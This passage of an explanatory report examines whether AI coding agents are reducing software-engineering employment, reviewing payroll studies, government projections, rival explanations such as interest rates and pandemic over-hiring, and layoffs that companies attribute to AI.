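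An employer has more reason to automate a task when fewer others remain. If the company spends $10 million to automate one task and 19 others remain, it still has to pay the engineer, but spending the same amount on the last task saves her whole salary. A reader of the post concluded that such workers will be "more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not". Rising pay and strong hiring are therefore weak evidence that engineers' jobs are safe for long.

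### New work for people

The best objection to this arithmetic is that it holds the list of tasks fixed. Engineers at Anthropic now spend much more of their time managing agents, a task that hardly existed a few years ago. Bessen found that of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, automation had largely eliminated only one by 2010, the elevator operator. Machines took over a great deal of work in those sixty years, but people mostly moved to other tasks within occupations that survived. If each project gains new human tasks as AI takes the old ones, the human share may never fall to 5%.

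But a new task adds to employment only while people do it better or more cheaply than AI. Earlier machines each did one kind of work, so a loom couldn't take over the jobs that cheap cloth created in shops. A coding agent that can learn most computer work can also learn to manage other agents, perhaps before people can be trained to do it. Tasks that customers or the law reserve for a person are safer, but if one person can sign off 50 projects a week, this work will employ far fewer people than building the projects did.

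People will always have a comparative advantage in something, because chips are limited and companies will use them where they gain most. This guarantees only that some work will remain for people, and doesn't determine what that work pays or whether it is in software. If AI does an engineer's day of work for $60, a company has little reason to pay a person more than that for the same work.

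## What employment data show so far

AI has not yet visibly reduced the total number of software engineers in the United States. But companies are hiring fewer young people into the jobs AI can help with most, including software engineering. The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month.

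### Young workers in the payroll records

According to a summary by Sivan, the first version of the study, from August 2025, found that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell 20% between October 2022 and July 2025, while the number of older developers held steady or grew.

The August 2026 revision by Brynjolfsson and colleagues emphasises a wider comparison, sorting occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up. Developers are in the most exposed fifth, along with accountants, receptionists and customer service staff. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in these more exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10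 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Some firms may have stopped hiring because business was bad. If those firms happen to employ many young people in exposed jobs, this comparison would wrongly point to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also compare jobs within the same firm, one age group at a time. They check whether employment in a firm's exposed jobs has fallen relative to its least exposed jobs since November 2022. Anything that affects all of the firm's jobs equally in a given month cancels out. These are the results for ages 22 to 25, converted to percentages:

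| Jobs, compared with the least exposed at the same firm | August 2025 version | Data to June 2026, same method | Data to June 2026, more small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | 11% lower | 5% lower, not significant | 7% lower |
| Second most exposed fifth | 10% lower | 12% lower | 11% lower |

The estimate for the most exposed fifth, which includes developers, roughly halved after the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing ones. As a result, the strictest comparison is now weakest for that group.

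ADP's clients also aren't typical of the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large census survey, where it was indistinguishable from zero. But in professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. At least half of American developers work in those industries, so the mismatch elsewhere matters less for developers.

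### Fewer hires, and no clear rise in unemployment

In the payroll data, employment of young people in exposed jobs has lagged behind that in the least exposed jobs because of weaker hiring. Young people in exposed jobs have been leaving or losing them less often since 2022, and their departures fell at least as much as those in the least exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention one partial exception, a Californian study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs.

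Base pay has changed much less than employment. For a while, pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers. This could be because companies mainly stopped hiring the lowest-paid juniors, which would raise the younger group's average pay.

An early-2026 Anthropic analysis looked for the same effects in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. It compared the quarter of workers whose tasks people most often hand to AI with the 30% whose tasks hardly appear in Anthropic's usage data. Computer programmers are the occupation most exposed to AI by this measure. The gap in unemployment between the two groups has risen only slightly since ChatGPT's release, and the rise is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

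Unemployment figures can miss people who never got a first job, because many have no previous occupation to report and some go back to studying. Anthropic also measured how often people aged 22 to 25 start new jobs. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which they start jobs in exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level, a drop that is only just statistically significant. Workers over 25 show no drop. The young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs or found different ones, so the 14% doesn't measure how many are out of work.

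Job advertisements fell earlier and further. *AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve study (Crane and Soto, 2026), cites data from the jobs site Indeed showing that openings for software developers fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023. Openings then stayed mostly flat and had risen slightly by early 2026. The decline therefore ended before coding agents could do much, and it didn't resume as they improved. Advertisements are an imperfect guide, since AI makes it easier for employers to post vacancies they have little intention of filling.

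There is less evidence from outside the United States. Crane and Soto cite a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who used Danish records and found that generative AI had hardly affected workers' pay or employment. The study predates the much stronger agents of 2026, so it provides little evidence about the effects of current tools.

### The official count and the missing jobs

The US government's newest figures, published in August 2026, still show growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* puts the number of developers at 1,717,800 in 2025 and their median pay at $135,980. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives 1,693,800 for 2024, so the total rose by about 1.4% in a year. The bureau has lowered its ten-year projection for developers considerably:

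| | Previous projection, 2024 to 2034 | New projection, 2025 to 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth over ten years | 15.8% | 10% |
| Average growth per year | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Jobs added | 267,700 | 174,700 |
| Developers at the end | 1,961,400 | 1,892,600 |

The new projection ends a year later than the old one but with about 69,000 fewer developers. The growth rate is still well above the 3% that the bureau expects for all occupations. In July 2026, when it still used the old projection, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) expected AI tools to fuel strong growth in computing jobs. In the new projection, the bureau also attributes growth partly to the development of AI software. Anthropic points out that the government's past projections have usually got the direction right but have been little better than extending the existing trend. The bureau's 10% is therefore weak evidence against a sudden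 change caused by AI.

Other counts disagree about whether employment has grown in recent years. ADP Research found that the United States employed fewer developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. Crane and Soto found that employment of "coders" grew 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and about 1% a year afterwards. They counted nearly 6 million people as coders, a much broader group than software developers that includes network administrators, database administrators and some scientists.

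Crane and Soto then estimated how many coders there would be if coders had kept the same share of jobs in each industry. Actual coder employment grew about three percentage points a year more slowly than this estimate, so a slump in the software industry can't be the whole explanation. The gap opened mostly from mid-2024 and amounts to roughly 500,000 jobs over three years.

Coder employment was still growing, so this doesn't mean 500,000 coders lost their jobs. Many people who would have taken the missing jobs presumably found work in other occupations, some of which may now involve more coding. The result also depends on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant.

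The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, worked with RAISE US on a similar estimate for all white-collar work in November 2026. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the institute found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. About 700,000 of that gap comes from a decline in white-collar employment since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The institute attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

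The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the growth of the 2010s would have continued. It also covers far more than software and doesn't separate AI from other causes. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (February 2026) also lists as causes that companies are correcting their pandemic over-hiring and streamlining their operations.

### What else could explain the slowdown

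In 2022, before AI could write much useful code, software companies had other reasons to hire less. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March. A change in tax law required companies to spread the deduction for research costs, including developers' salaries, over several years instead of taking it at once. People also went back to spending offline, and companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic had too many staff. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites two papers that found hiring in jobs exposed to AI began to fall after the first rate rise but before ChatGPT's release.

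The available comparisons rule out some versions of these explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence against it | What it could still explain |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic over-hiring | Young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell well below its pre-pandemic position | Cuts by firms that had hired too many engineers in particular |
| Higher interest rates | Allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to rates leaves the gap unchanged | Cuts in software, since the sensitivity measure mainly reflects industries that make goods |
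| Tax treatment of software development | The gap is as large without computer jobs, and coder growth also slowed in industries with few coders | Part of the slowdown among developers |
| Offshoring and remote work | The gap also appears in jobs that people can't do remotely | Developers' jobs moving abroad, since they can work remotely |
| Spending moved from staff to AI | Comparing jobs within a firm removes cuts that affect everyone equally | Cuts aimed at engineers to pay for chips or AI subscriptions |

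We can learn little about software engineers from two of the most reassuring checks. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers stays at 19%. Something is therefore affecting young people in other exposed jobs too, but the check can't show what is happening to engineers because it excludes them. The other check, which covers only jobs that people can't do remotely, also excludes engineers. The tax change and offshoring could have hurt engineers while AI reduced hiring in customer service.

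Over-hiring also explains more for the software industry than for jobs exposed to AI overall. Crane and Soto found that total employment in industries with many coders is close to its pre-pandemic trend. Those industries grew unusually fast until 2022 and then shrank slightly, which looks like a return to that trend. Over-hiring less easily explains why coders' *share* of jobs in those industries also fell.

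Across all exposed occupations, employment of young workers rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed group by mid-2020 and has fallen about 30 points since. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom, and were complete by November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a correction should have stopped there, and that interest rates can't easily explain a gap that kept widening after rates peaked.

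This argument is weaker than it looks, because the gap could still be widening in 2026 even if its cause is no longer getting stronger. People stay in the 22-to-25 age group for up to four years. If companies cut junior hiring in 2023 and never restored it, the number of young employees could keep falling until about 2027, as those hired earlier reach 26.

The gap hasn't widened faster as AI improved, either. It reached 15% in the 32 months to July 2025, growing about half a percentage point a month. Coding agents became far more capable and much more common in the next 11 months, and the gap grew by another four points, slightly less per month than before. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the gap to widen faster, although companies may take longer than 11 months to change their hiring.

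The best evidence that AI has reduced employment comes from how people use it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to carry out whole tasks, but not consistently in those where they use it more as a helper. The effect shrinks steadily with age. Interest rates and over-hiring wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. Employment in the most exposed jobs also fell most sharply in the states where people use Claude most, though those states differ in other ways too.

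Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimated gap from 18% to 9%. The data don't show which estimate is better. If the pandemic damaged students' education, or demand for graduates weakened for other reasons, the 9% estimate is better. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect.

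### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Hiring statistics don't record why a company hired fewer people, but executives often explain layoffs in public. Narayanan and Kapoor examined three prominent cases from 2026 and argue that AI was mostly a convenient excuse, a practice known as "AI washing":

- **Block**, the company behind Cash App, cut 4,000 jobs in February. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI made smaller teams possible. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure, and a data scientist who left said she had seen "very limited gains in productivity".
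- **Snap** cut about 1,000 jobs in April, mainly citing AI, which it said wrote 65% of its new code. An activist investor had just demanded lower costs. About 150 of the cuts were in various roles in the augmented reality division, whereas cuts caused by AI would presumably have affected programmers throughout the company.
- **Intuit** announced 3,000 cuts in May, alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Reporters connected the two, but the chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI".

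Companies have a reason to exaggerate AI's role in their staffing decisions. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial trouble.

Companies are much less willing to name AI on official forms. In March 2025, New York added a box about AI to the notice that employers must file before a mass layoff. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none of them ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had done so, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by the notices. Employers choose whether to tick the box, and may fear bad publicity if they do. The notices also leave out reduced hiring, which is where the payroll data show the change.

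A *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world suggests that staff cuts linked to AI have so far been based more on expectations than on results. In it, 21% said they had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39% had made smaller ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use. Narayanan and Kapoor take the tenfold difference as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about AI replacing workers.

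They may be right about the executives, but a job that a company cuts by mistake is still lost. Crane and Soto explain why a company might have good reason to act early. Hiring and firing both cost money, so managers who expect to need fewer engineers in a year or two have reason to stop hiring now. Employment then falls before productivity rises. If expectations about AI really caused the cut, it counts as displacement, although the company may have to rehire if the AI performs worse than expected.

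The 21% figure probably overstates how often this happens. An executive who blames AI in a layoff memo can do the same in a survey, and the question covers all kinds of staff. If a fifth of American companies had made large extra cuts, departures from exposed jobs should also have risen, but they fell in the payroll data. Companies that anticipate AI are probably mostly leaving vacancies unfilled, which looks the same in the statistics as a hiring freeze caused by high interest rates.

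### How soon displacement would show

If companies displace engineers by not hiring, total employment will fall slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and software testers together. About 18,500 of these come from growth, which leaves roughly 87,600 to replace people who retire or change occupation, or 4.6% of the 1.9 million jobs. The table shows what would happen if fewer people entered the occupation and nobody was laid off:

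| People entering, compared with the projection | Change in total employment per year |
|---|---|
| As projected | +1.0% |
| A quarter fewer | −0.4% |
| Half as many | −1.8% |
| None | −4.6% |

A drop of about 17% in new entrants would be enough to stop employment growth. But even if companies hired nobody new, employment would take more than two years to fall by 10%.

The unemployment rate would be a poor way to detect job losses among developers. Anthropic estimates that its comparison could detect a rise in unemployment of about one percentage point among the most exposed quarter of workers. That quarter contains about 40 million people, so one point is 400,000. If nobody else in exposed work lost their job, nearly a quarter of all American developers could lose theirs before the comparison clearly showed it. Researchers can look at developers separately, but the household survey includes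 so few of them that the results vary widely from month to month.

Official counts of each occupation are more reliable but slow to reflect changes. The government's survey of employers combines three years of responses, so if developer employment suddenly fell by 9%, the published figure might show a drop of only about 3% after a year.

Payroll data would show a change first. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates its *Canaries dashboard* every month, using ADP's records to track employment by age and exposure to AI. Large layoffs of engineers would probably be visible there within a few months. A further fall in junior hiring would show up among 22- to 25-year-olds long before it noticeably changed the total for all ages.

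It would take much longer to establish that AI was the cause. Economists are still arguing about a slowdown that began in 2022. The most useful comparison would be between similar firms that do and don't give engineering work to agents, although firms that adopt AI may differ in other ways. Researchers can't currently make this comparison with ADP's records, because the firms are anonymous and researchers can't tell which ones use AI.
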